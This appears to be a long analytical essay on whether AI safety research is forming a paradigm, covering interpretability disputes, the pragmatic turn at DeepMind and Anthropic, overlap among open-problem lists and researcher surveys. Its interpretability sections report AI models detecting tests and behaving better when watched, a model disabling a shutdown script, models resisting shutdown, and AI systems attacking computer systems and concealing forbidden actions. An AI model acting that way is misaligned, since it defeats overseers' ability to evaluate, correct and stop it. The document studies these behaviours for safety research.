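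Cammarata blamed the confusing neurons in that model on design faults and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. For a modern language model, he estimated that about 90% of what he calls neuron poles (positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. These two figures come from different models and tools, and Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what a person counts as one job.

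In November, his colleagues published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of a language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text will usually have nothing to do with the neuron's subject.

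Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons contribute to the output. They describe a neuron that promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These uses would seem unrelated to someone who looked only at the inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

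Within weeks, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied by applying Goodfire's measure to 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed grew about twentyfold, because the largest model has many more neurons. Explaining a single prediction therefore involves more neurons in a larger model, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

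This dispute looks like a sign of immaturity because it concerns the field's basic unit. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (2026), an essay by CarolusRenniusVitellius, argues that researchers also still need a clearer account of the next level up, the circuit. Yet both sides of the neuron dispute used the same measurement, and an outsider could repeat it on other models almost at once. The early electricians who disagreed about which effects were electrical had nothing comparable.

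Researchers also share tools. Anthropic published the J-lens, a method for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation, and another group improved it. In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey combined that improvement with their own and released the code. Shone and Dunlap used the original lens in their work on neurons. Tools can accumulate this way even while researchers disagree about what the tools reveal.

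### The pragmatic turn

Mechanistic interpretability originally had an ambitious aim. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a 2021 Anthropic paper that compared it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers hoped this would let them explain safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built.

Nanda and seven colleagues at DeepMind gave up this aim for their own team in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They planned to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, and to judge progress by proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for the real goal. For example, researchers who want to catch scheming AI systems in future can train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find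 it.

The main example came from Anthropic. In the company's usual alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the same case to argue for simple methods, since this kind of steering had worked better than more complex methods.

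The DeepMind team was also reacting to its own experience. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and had measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody knew what error would be low enough, or how a lower error related to the tool's usefulness. The team learned more from practical tests. For instance, it had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' latents to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The autoencoders were still good at finding things that nobody had thought to look for.

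Second-wave researchers had a shared puzzle and a shared score, as in normal science, but they lacked a theory connecting the score to what they wanted to know.

Nanda and colleagues pointed out that proxy tasks can fail in the same way. A lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly plans to lie would do well on an easy test but miss real deception. They wanted researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal.

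They also recommended trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve a model's internals. In one experiment, DeepMind's Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated clearly that the shutdown did, it always complied. Others later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

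One reader took the new approach as a sign of maturity and quoted Kuhn's remark that a paradigm wins by solving problems its practitioners consider acute. Another, who helped write the 2021 list, said he had left interpretability out of it because he was sceptical of the research, and thought this outcome was foreseeable. Someone comparing only the lists could not have known that its absence as a main entry was deliberate.

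The approach had supporters beyond DeepMind. Arb Research gave pragmatic interpretability its own entry in the 2025 review and estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked on it full time. Work on the older tools also continued. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson at Anthropic reported in *Circuits Updates* that they were developing a new kind of sparse autoencoder.

### Usefulness and understanding

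The objection to this change is that researchers who have to show quick results will stop trying to understand networks. The forum essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* describes two scoreboards, one for whether researchers learned how a model works and one for whether they improved a practical measure. Work on internals is slow and expensive, but on the practical scoreboard it competes with cheaper methods that ignore internals. Only the research that scores best there will survive, even if other projects taught people more.

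The essay's example is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models, one that turns an activation into a written description and one that reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

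The descriptions became more informative as training went on, although nothing in the training requires them to be true. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with independent methods. They also acknowledged that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the model writing the description might infer things the activation does not contain.

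This is hardly an explanation by the standards of the second wave, since it replaces one network that people don't understand with a report from another such network. But it succeeds by the practical standard, because AI agents that had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model in a test did better with the tool than without it.

Some critics ask what the practical work will achieve overall. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* contrasts this work with the older aim, which might have led to guarantees, such as certainty that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs. The writer suspects that pragmatic work only makes existing strategies somewhat more effective. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued from history that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world and would have done worse science if they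 had tried.

Someone replied to that comment that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that many people think such improvements can greatly reduce the risk from AI. Nanda and colleagues accepted that undirected research might produce the most important discoveries and wanted some of the field to continue with it, but they thought researchers already did too much of it because they enjoy it. The disagreement is partly about how much undirected research the field should do, and depends on how much time people think is left before AI systems become dangerous.

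### Two laboratories

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the preceding year, it had turned to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to research that describes models' thinking at other levels of detail.

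One of his reasons was that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers who can no longer rely on what a model writes need a way to inspect its activations. They also need to find out why models misbehave, because AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

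Lindsey reported that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going well. Tools that do this translation now underlie monitors on deployed models, although the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

The two teams did not reach this position independently. DeepMind's main example was the work of Lindsey's team, Lindsey commented on a draft of DeepMind's post, and he and Nanda both helped write the 2025 list. Both teams also work for companies that have to decide whether each new model is safe to release. Their similar change of direction is therefore weaker evidence for the pragmatic view than it would be if they had little contact and worked for different kinds of employers.

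Interpretability may still have produced a shared standard. Both teams expect a method to be useful in practice, and researchers who disagree with them about the basic unit now accept the same kind of test. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with other tools on safety tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did. A supporter of sparse autoencoders could run the same comparison and would have to take the result seriously.

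The teams apply the standard differently. DeepMind advises most researchers to let a proxy task guide their work, or at least to find one within a few weeks. Lindsey, by DeepMind's account, considers such tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful along the way, and his team often just explores an odd behaviour until somebody can explain it.

Researchers agree less on a goal than they once did. Cammarata thinks the prospects for understanding whole networks may be far better than he had feared, and Sharkey was still looking for a way to decompose them completely. Not all the large companies are losing interest in such work. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and its chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

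A mature science can also drop a goal. Physicists stopped looking for a mechanical cause of gravity after Newton's theory had succeeded without one. DeepMind and Anthropic set aside complete reverse engineering because it was difficult and other work was urgent, although no theory had shown that it was unnecessary. If Goodfire's results hold up in the largest models, complete reverse engineering could quickly become attractive again.

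The practical standard may still depend on that older goal. When Lindsey's team subtracted the direction for recognising tests, misbehaviour rose from 0% to 8%, and the natural conclusion was that the model had been hiding its faults. But the direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it caused some of the faults it seemed to reveal. Nanda and colleagues mention this possibility but consider it unlikely in this case. Both explanations fit the 8% result, so a researcher has to know what the direction represents inside the model to tell them apart.

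## Whether the lists are independent evidence

Open-problem lists may name the same problem because their authors independently judged it important. They may also match because they share authors or a funder, because their authors set out to agree, or because everyone was studying the same kind of AI system. In any of those cases, a fifth matching list adds much less evidence than the first.

### The same names

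Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore list, has worked on more of these documents than anyone else. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists him and Xander Davies as the central writers and organisers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) credits him with a major contribution. He also helped write the 2025 interpretability list by Sharkey and colleagues and was a writing coordinator for the 2025 Singapore list.

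These five lists, together with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) and the 2021 list by Hendrycks and colleagues, make seven. Six people took part in at least three of them:

| Person | Lists |
|---|---|
| Stephen Casper | Human feedback 2023, language models 2024, interpretability 2025, Singapore 2025 and 2026 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Language models 2024, Singapore 2025 and 2026 |
| Tegan Maharaj | Language models 2024, Singapore 2025 and 2026 |
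| Max Tegmark | Interpretability 2025, Singapore 2025 and 2026 |
| Dan Hendrycks | The 2021 list, Singapore 2025 and 2026 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | The 2016 and 2021 lists, Singapore 2025 |

The 2023 and 2024 lists are especially closely connected. Seven of the 32 people who wrote the 2023 list also helped write the 2024 list, which has 42 authors, and two more of those 42 had commented on a draft of the 2023 list. Acknowledgements show other connections. Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini, the first two names on the 2021 list, did not help write the 2024 list, but Anwar and colleagues thank both of them for comments.

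These documents are not fully independent evidence, because some of the same people worked on them. The two Singapore editions share about 35 contributors, including 12 of the 14 members of the 2026 steering committee. The 2026 edition also draws on the second International AI Safety Report, and at least ten of Bengio's co-authors on that report contributed to the Singapore list.

On the other hand, none of the six people who wrote the 2016 list contributed to the 2026 Singapore list, and most of the people who wrote the 2023 and 2024 lists worked on only one of the seven. But counting shared names is a crude measure, because a lead writer has far more influence over a text than someone who sent in two comments. It therefore probably understates the importance of Casper's part in five lists.

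Shared authors are also mild evidence that a community exists, since Kuhn identified communities partly by who sees whose drafts. But paradigms and fashions both need such a community, so its existence wouldn't show that a paradigm is forming.

### Who paid for the lists

The lists have no common paymaster:

| List | Who commissioned, funded or organised it |
|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues, 2023 | The acknowledgements name no funder, but thank AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT |
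| Anwar and colleagues, 2024 | The acknowledgements name no funder, and most authors worked at universities |
| Sharkey and colleagues, 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Each organisation published its own |
| Singapore, 2025 and 2026 | Singapore organised the meetings, and officials from a government agency helped to coordinate the writing |

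A single funder cannot have dictated all of these lists, but funders can also influence lists through the researchers they support. The 2025 review by Arb Research covers roughly 70 research agendas and names Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, as a funder of at least 25 of them. That funder also paid for the review. A researcher who hopes for a grant has a reason to describe a project under one of the funder's headings, and may later put that heading in a list.

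Companies have influence too. Anwar and colleagues cite research showing that a large majority of AI researchers have received money from big technology companies. They criticise the companies' agendas for promoting research directions each company already favoured, and present their own mostly academic authorship as an improvement.

Many newcomers also learn about the field from a small set of institutions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a "parallel universe" in which young researchers can get training, find funding and publish their work without leaving the field. Two of these researchers could write similar lists without meeting, because they had learned what the open problems were from the same sources.

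### Lists written to reach agreement

The organisers of the Singapore Conference on AI wanted a document that would bring together "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". Attendees commented on a draft compiled from earlier lists. People who are given a draft can ask for changes, but they are less likely to propose a completely different way of dividing up the field.

The choice of subject also made agreement easier. Both editions leave out policy research and highlight "areas of mutual interest", research that rival companies or countries could share with little disadvantage to themselves. The contributors compared this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. The 2025 participants included the head of MIRI, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, and employees of companies that are trying to build it. They could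 work on the same document because it did not cover whether anyone should build such systems.

Being named in the document is also weaker evidence of agreement than signing it. The 2025 edition lists conference participants who contributed to the process in their individual capacities, but they did not necessarily all endorse every entry. Neither edition has a section for dissenting views. The 2026 contributors acknowledged that they ranked the research objectives differently, but readers cannot tell which objectives they disagreed about or how many people were on each side.

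Suppose two camps each have ten priorities and share four. If they write separate lists, a reader can see that the overlap is 40%. If they write one list together, they might include only the four shared problems, so that everyone agrees with the whole list, or all 16 problems (10 + 10 − 4), so that each camp finds its own ten there. Either joint list would look like a consensus, and a reader couldn't tell from it that the overlap was 40%.

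Anwar and colleagues filtered out disagreement differently, by choosing challenges that were "imminent, and relatively undisputed". They referred readers elsewhere for more speculative problems and deliberately left out agent foundations and systems with provable safety. That was sensible for a document meant to help new researchers find a topic, but citing the result as evidence that researchers agree would be circular, because Anwar and colleagues had already set aside what was in dispute. They also complained that academics disagreed about the risks of AI and how to reduce them, and so could not "speak with one voice" to policymakers.

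### The same technology

Researchers who work separately are likely to list similar problems if they study the same systems. Since 2022, most safety researchers have studied large language models. Prompt injection appears in the lists of 2023, 2024 and 2026 because anyone can see that hostile text sometimes takes control of these models. A security engineer and a philosopher worried about superintelligence could both include it without sharing a theory of why AI is dangerous.

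Some of the agreement between the lists may come from machine learning in general rather than from AI safety. Casper and colleagues noted that many of the problems they listed occur throughout machine learning, not only with human feedback. Machine-learning researchers already share methods, benchmarks and ideas about what makes a good experiment. They bring these to safety work, and the result can look like a paradigm for AI safety even if it doesn't address the questions particular to that field.

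Agreement of this kind may not last as the technology changes. Anwar and colleagues limited their list to language models because research interest in them was surging and companies were quickly turning them into products. They expected that larger models might solve or sidestep some of the 18 challenges, and that new developments would reveal others.

Language models came partly from within the field, however. *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of alignment research by former OpenAI employee Richard Ngo, describes how people concerned with safety helped create them. These people included three of the six who wrote the 2016 list. Dario Amodei led the effort to scale up GPT-3. Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, although he has argued that it was not very important to ChatGPT's success. John Schulman worked on WebGPT, which Ngo calls the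 direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

Ngo believes that this work mostly advanced AI capabilities in the name of safety, and he now favours agent foundations, so other participants would tell the story differently. But his account is useful for its dates. Around 2018, Amodei wrote a long unpublished document arguing for the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, roughly that existing methods would keep improving as developers used more computing power. Researchers who chose to study language models then were acting on an uncommon theory of how AI would develop. By 2024, the models were so widely used that researchers could choose to study them without holding any such theory. The early choices are therefore better evidence of a common framework than the far more numerous later ones.

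Comparing lists from before and after the change of technology removes some of this effect. Reward hacking passes this test because researchers found it in the simple agents of 2016 and then again in language models, while prompt injection fails because nobody could have listed it for those agents. The comparison cannot remove the influence of shared authors, since Schulman and Steinhardt worked on both the 2016 and 2021 lists.

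### Problems on which people can make progress

John Wentworth has an explanation that does not require any contact between the people who wrote the lists. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), he compared safety researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth imagined two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when its answers cannot be trusted. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, realises she has made no progress, and switches subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides of a question for a judge. He soon gets modest results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. It is very hard to measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely,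 but easy to see that he has produced something.

A difference in how often people give up would be enough to change which problems the field works on. Suppose equal numbers of researchers start on an easy problem and a hard one, and each year 80% of those on the easy problem and 20% of those on the hard one continue. After three years, 51.2% (0.8³) of the first group and 0.8% (0.2³) of the second remain. About 98% of the remaining researchers are then working on the easy problem, even though nobody has shown that it is more important.

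Wentworth added two other causes. He thought people who glimpse the core of a hard problem often flinch and find a reason to work on something simpler. He also thought the head of an AI company tends to adopt whichever theory of safety lets the company keep building. His argument about selection is stronger than his argument about flinching, which relies on guesses about other people's motives. He acknowledged that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on.

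The lists were compiled using similar criteria. Anwar and colleagues looked for problems that were ready for research, and made each question roughly the size of a dissertation. Arb Research's compilers admit that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", by which they mean work that somebody could already write a paper about. Ten separate groups using such criteria could produce similar lists even if none of them knew how to start on the most important problem.

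Several people disputed Wentworth's conclusion. One reviewer of his essay thought that much of what he called searching under the streetlight was correct prioritisation, since effort is better spent where it can achieve something. Another commenter said that when GPT-2 wrote a story about unicorns in 2019, it was unclear whether this was a step towards general intelligence or just an amusing trick, and that interpretability might be in the same position now. Wentworth partly agreed, saying that interpretability would plausibly be on track to deal with the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seemed to have.

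Kuhn's account favours these critics in one respect. An exemplar is a solved problem, so a field that refused to work on tractable problems would never get one. Franklin's exemplar was his explanation of the Leyden jar, a device he could hold and test. But most tractable problems do not produce an exemplar. Researchers improved the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders, for example, without producing one.

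Another commenter granted that working outwards from easy problems is generally a good way to do science before a field has a paradigm. The commenter expected alignment researchers to succeed eventually by this method, but thought it would take far too long, because AI developers are setting the deadline and the solution depends on aspects of minds that nobody has yet conceived of. If that is right, AI safety could be forming a paradigm but not soon enough for researchers to use it.

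### What convergence adds to the odds

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% probability that AI safety is forming a paradigm, and then learns that its open-problem lists have converged. Convergence is 90% likely if a paradigm is forming. The table shows the result for two estimates of how likely it is otherwise:

| Chance of convergence without a paradigm | Calculation | New probability of a paradigm |
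|---|---|---|
| 60% | (0.25 × 0.9) ÷ (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.6) | 33% |
| 20% | (0.25 × 0.9) ÷ (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2) | 60% |

Shared sources matter even more to someone who counts each list as separate evidence. Suppose a list that names the familiar problems is 1.5 times as likely to appear if a paradigm is forming as if one is not. Five independent lists would multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and raise the probability from 25% to 72%. If four of the lists copied the fifth, the probability would rise only to 33%.

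The present lists fit the 60% figure better than the 20% figure, because shared authors, a wish for consensus and a common technology could produce considerable overlap without any paradigm. The two lists from 2016 are still the best candidate for independent agreement, since MIRI's list and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" were based on quite different views of how to study AI, although Christiano was a link between the two groups that wrote them.

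Several observations would justify the lower figure, including a match between lists by people who had not seen each other's drafts. The organisers of another Singapore meeting could easily test this by asking every participant to name five problems before sending out any text, then publishing the answers alongside the final document. Matches would be stronger evidence if they came from people with conflicting assumptions, such as agent foundations theorists and engineers who train chatbots, and if both groups described the same test for a solution.

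Agreement on a problem that has produced few papers and little funding would also be stronger evidence, because selection for easy progress should have removed it from the lists. Historians could also check whether members of fields that stayed divided for decades still named the same open problems. If they did in only about one such field in five, that would support the 20% figure.

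## What surveys of researchers show about agreement

Survey respondents answer separately, so nobody has to accept a compromise text. But most surveys of AI researchers provide a ready-made set of problems or statements, so they can show that respondents value the same ones, but not that respondents would have thought of the same ones themselves. They also reach few safety researchers, because the field is small and most people don't respond to the invitation.

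### Ratings of 105 research areas

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) ranked technical research on AI safety and security for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The team asked specialists to rate 105 research areas, excluding policy, between December 2024 and March 2025. They based the areas mainly on the 2024 list by Anwar and colleagues, which they revised after consulting about 15 experts. The survey therefore measures how much specialists value the entries on an existing list and is not an independent source of problems.

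O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers cited as examples of each area, and 53 took part. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements. The first, on importance, was that resolving the area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. They multiplied the two average ratings to get a score for promise. Monitoring AI agents, for example, scored 4.67 × 4.22, or 19.7 out of 25.

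The top-ranked area was forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow, followed by tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and tests for deception and scheming. Traditional machine-learning theory came last. Decision theory and embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they act on), both central to MIRI's 2014 programme, came 53rd and 59th of the 76 areas with enough ratings to rank.

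Theory ranks low partly because of how the tractability question was worded. Someone who thinks agent foundations are vital but will take decades should give them a low score for what $10 million can do in two years. But the two areas' importance ratings, 3.70 and 3.55, were also lower than those of the top-ranked areas.

The samples are tiny, with 546 assessments in total, or about five per area. The top-ranked area's perfect importance score comes from only three people. If half of all specialists would give an area a 5, three picked at random would all do so one time in eight. Eight areas had only three importance ratings, so if specialists were split this way on each of them, about one would get a perfect score by chance.

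Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. They include every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. They also include safe reinforcement learning for systems other than language models, the closest match to the 2016 problem of safe exploration. The lack of ratings may only reflect who answered the survey. 84% of the respondents who described their background worked in machine learning or computer science, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that popular machine learning topics attracted more replies.

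### How much agreement the variance shows

O'Brien and colleagues measured agreement by the variance of the ratings, roughly the average squared distance from the mean. If ratings are spread evenly over the five possible answers, the mean is 3 and the variance is

(4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) ÷ 5 = 2.

If everyone gives the same answer, the variance is zero. For small samples, statisticians usually divide by one less than the number of ratings, as O'Brien and colleagues did, which makes the variance somewhat larger.

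The variance of the importance ratings was 0.50 for monitoring AI agents and 2.95 for "feature and circuit analysis", a branch of interpretability. This looks like a very large difference, but part of it is arithmetic. An area can average close to 5 only if nearly everyone rates it highly, which leaves little room for disagreement. For *n* ratings with mean *m*, the variance cannot be more than

(5 − *m*)(*m* − 1) × *n* ÷ (*n* − 1),

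which it would reach if every answer were a 1 or a 5. For monitoring agents, this maximum is ⅓ × 3⅔ × 9 ÷ 8, or about 1.38. The following table applies the formula to several areas:

| Research area | Importance ratings | Mean | Variance | Maximum for that mean | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 14 | 4.14 | 0.44 | 2.90 | 15% |
| Security of systems with many agents | 7 | 4.57 | 0.29 | 1.79 | 16% |
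| Detecting hidden capabilities | 16 | 4.38 | 0.38 | 2.25 | 17% |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 8 | 4.38 | 0.55 | 2.41 | 23% |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 0.50 | 1.38 | 36% |
| Interpretability foundations | 8 | 3.38 | 2.55 | 4.41 | 58% |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 7 | 3.43 | 2.95 | 4.45 | 66% |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | 3.92 | 2.63 | 3.45 | 76% |

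After this correction, specialists still disagreed more about circuits than about monitoring agents, but by much less. The variance for circuits is about six times that for monitoring agents, but less than twice as high when each is measured as a share of its maximum. The correction also partly explains why the five areas that O'Brien and colleagues list as having the strongest consensus all rank among the 15 most promising, as one would expect if high averages force low variances.

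The published figures are precise enough to work out the individual ratings in some cases. For monitoring agents, the nine ratings must have been seven 5s, a 4 and a 3. For circuits, the seven ratings must have been either 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 or 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 5, 5. Either way, nobody chose the middle of the scale, and two or three of the seven thought the work unimportant. Some specialists therefore disagree sharply about circuits, but seven people are too few to show how common each view is. If one person had answered 4 instead of 1, the variance would have fallen from 2.95 to 1.81.

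The 12 ratings for verifiable architectures are better evidence of two camps. Seven or eight people gave the area a 5, three or four gave it a 1 or a 2, and none chose the middle. Respondents agreed most on detecting hidden capabilities, which includes catching models that deliberately do badly on tests. Of the 16 people who rated it, seven gave it a 5, eight a 4 and one a 3.

### Agreement on detection, disagreement on remedies

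Specialists apparently agree more about which dangers to look for than about how to prevent them. O'Brien and colleagues describe the five areas where they found the strongest consensus as all related to evaluation, monitoring or detection. The areas with the most disagreement mostly concern ways of making systems safe, such as verifiable architectures, secure data centres and protection against tampering.

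Within interpretability, respondents agreed on validating and applying the methods but not on circuits or foundations. Seven or eight people rated each of these areas, probably mostly the same people, since respondents chose whole categories to rate. They disagreed about circuits months before DeepMind's interpretability team announced its turn to practical tests. The raters were specialists, and someone who considers circuits a dead end is less likely to work on interpretability and therefore to have rated it. A survey of the whole field might find more opposition or more indifference.

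Broad support for scalable oversight can hide disagreement about methods. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that funders support "scalable oversight tools" and cite strong expert consensus. But debate between AI systems ranked 32nd and averaged 4.10 for importance, while recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate other AI systems, ranked 63rd and averaged 3.22. Funders therefore can't choose a method just from knowing that researchers value scalable oversight.

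Respondents could also agree for different reasons. Someone worried about terrorism and someone worried about an AI takeover could both strongly agree that monitoring agents would reduce the risk of 100 deaths. They might still disagree about what the monitor should look for.

O'Brien and colleagues came closer to testing for shared standards when they asked which indicators would best measure progress in each area. On evaluation methods, respondents suggested borrowing from experimental psychology, such as checking that a test measures what it is supposed to. One wrote that anything that brings "clarity and focus to the science of evaluations" would help enormously. These specialists seem to have valued the subject partly because it lacked good standards. Two researchers can therefore both give a problem a 5 when one thinks the field is ready to solve it and the other thinks the field first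 has to learn how to measure it.

### What alignment researchers expected their colleagues to say

An older survey shows how well researchers knew one another's priorities. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes the answers of about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. AE Studio, which does its own alignment research, recruited nearly all of the respondents by posting on two forums and gave $40 to charity for each eligible participant. Respondents rated how promising they found research directions from the 2023 edition of the Shallow Review, then predicted how the alignment community would rate them.

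The respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, followed by practical work on existing models, such as removing deception or editing a model. They were less keen on having AI solve alignment and least keen on theory. They also predicted this order accurately, so they at least knew which kinds of work their colleagues favoured, despite the Shallow Review's complaint that the field lacked common knowledge.

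The surveyed researchers misjudged some of their colleagues' views. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years but thought that most others did. They mostly disagreed that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are incompatible, but expected the community to agree. They were also more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment in time than they expected their colleagues to be.

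A newcomer can learn a field's priorities from its job advertisements, grants and papers without learning why people hold them. The accurate predictions may therefore reflect what was visible in the field more than any shared theory. About 60% of the respondents were themselves newcomers, with less than two years of work on alignment.

The respondents generally did not think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before artificial general intelligence arrived, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. In written comments, they complained of a lack of consensus on research strategy, a few overly influential leaders, and no objective way to measure a project's impact. AE Studio used a language model to summarise these comments. It acknowledged having strong views of its own, and the results support its preference for neglected approaches. Even so, doubts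 about coverage are hard to reconcile with a mature paradigm, in which researchers expect their framework to contain the means of solving its problems.

AE Studio suspected that people preferred evaluations and interpretability because researchers could make quick, visible progress in those areas. This resembles Wentworth's argument about looking under the streetlight. The survey can't test this explanation because researchers could call a direction promising if they thought it was important or if they thought it was easy to publish on.

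AE Studio's sampling method is another reason for caution. The company also surveyed about 250 people in effective altruism and concluded that they considered AI risk less promising than global health or animal welfare. In a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, someone who had worked on much larger surveys of the same community said this conclusion was overstated. In those surveys, global poverty ranked only marginally ahead of AI risk, and animal welfare ranked well behind both. Nobody has published a comparable check on AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers, which had a smaller sample recruited through the same kind of forum post.

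Respondents to both surveys of research priorities ranked evaluations near the top and theory near the bottom, although the surveys used different lists and questions. This is fair evidence that researchers shared priorities in 2024 and early 2025. It is weaker evidence that they reached those priorities independently, since many respondents probably read the same papers and applied to the same funders.

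### How safety leaders would spend more money

In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only meeting on existential risk surveyed the attendees, and 59 allowed their answers to be published. The median respondent put the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 at 25%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half fell between 14% and 50%.

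Some of this spread comes from how respondents interpreted the question, so two people could expect the same future and report quite different probabilities. One respondent did not count a loss of power if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

A field can have a paradigm without agreeing on the probability of disaster, because that probability depends on what governments and companies do as well as on technical research. Physicists can similarly agree on how a nuclear bomb works and disagree about the chance of a war. Attendees also disagreed about how well alignment was going, which matters more to whether the field has a paradigm. Some thought that alignment might be solvable and that developers had largely dealt with worrying behaviour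 in recent models. Others thought current models were already misaligned in a way that would be catastrophic at higher levels of capability. Because they were judging the same generation of models, they disagreed about what the evidence shows and what would count as success.

Attendees also disagreed about whether having AI systems do alignment research was a real strategy. The account of these debates drew on memos the attendees had written. An AI model wrote most of the account, and the organisers checked it.

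The leaders could choose up to three of 14 subfields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. The leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. If everyone had picked three at random, about 21% (3 ÷ 14) would have chosen each subfield.

The question was about additional resources, so these respondents may have considered technical research important but thought it already had enough money. Open-problem lists mostly cover the technical problems that remain, so they cannot show whether the people who endorse them would spend additional money on technical work.

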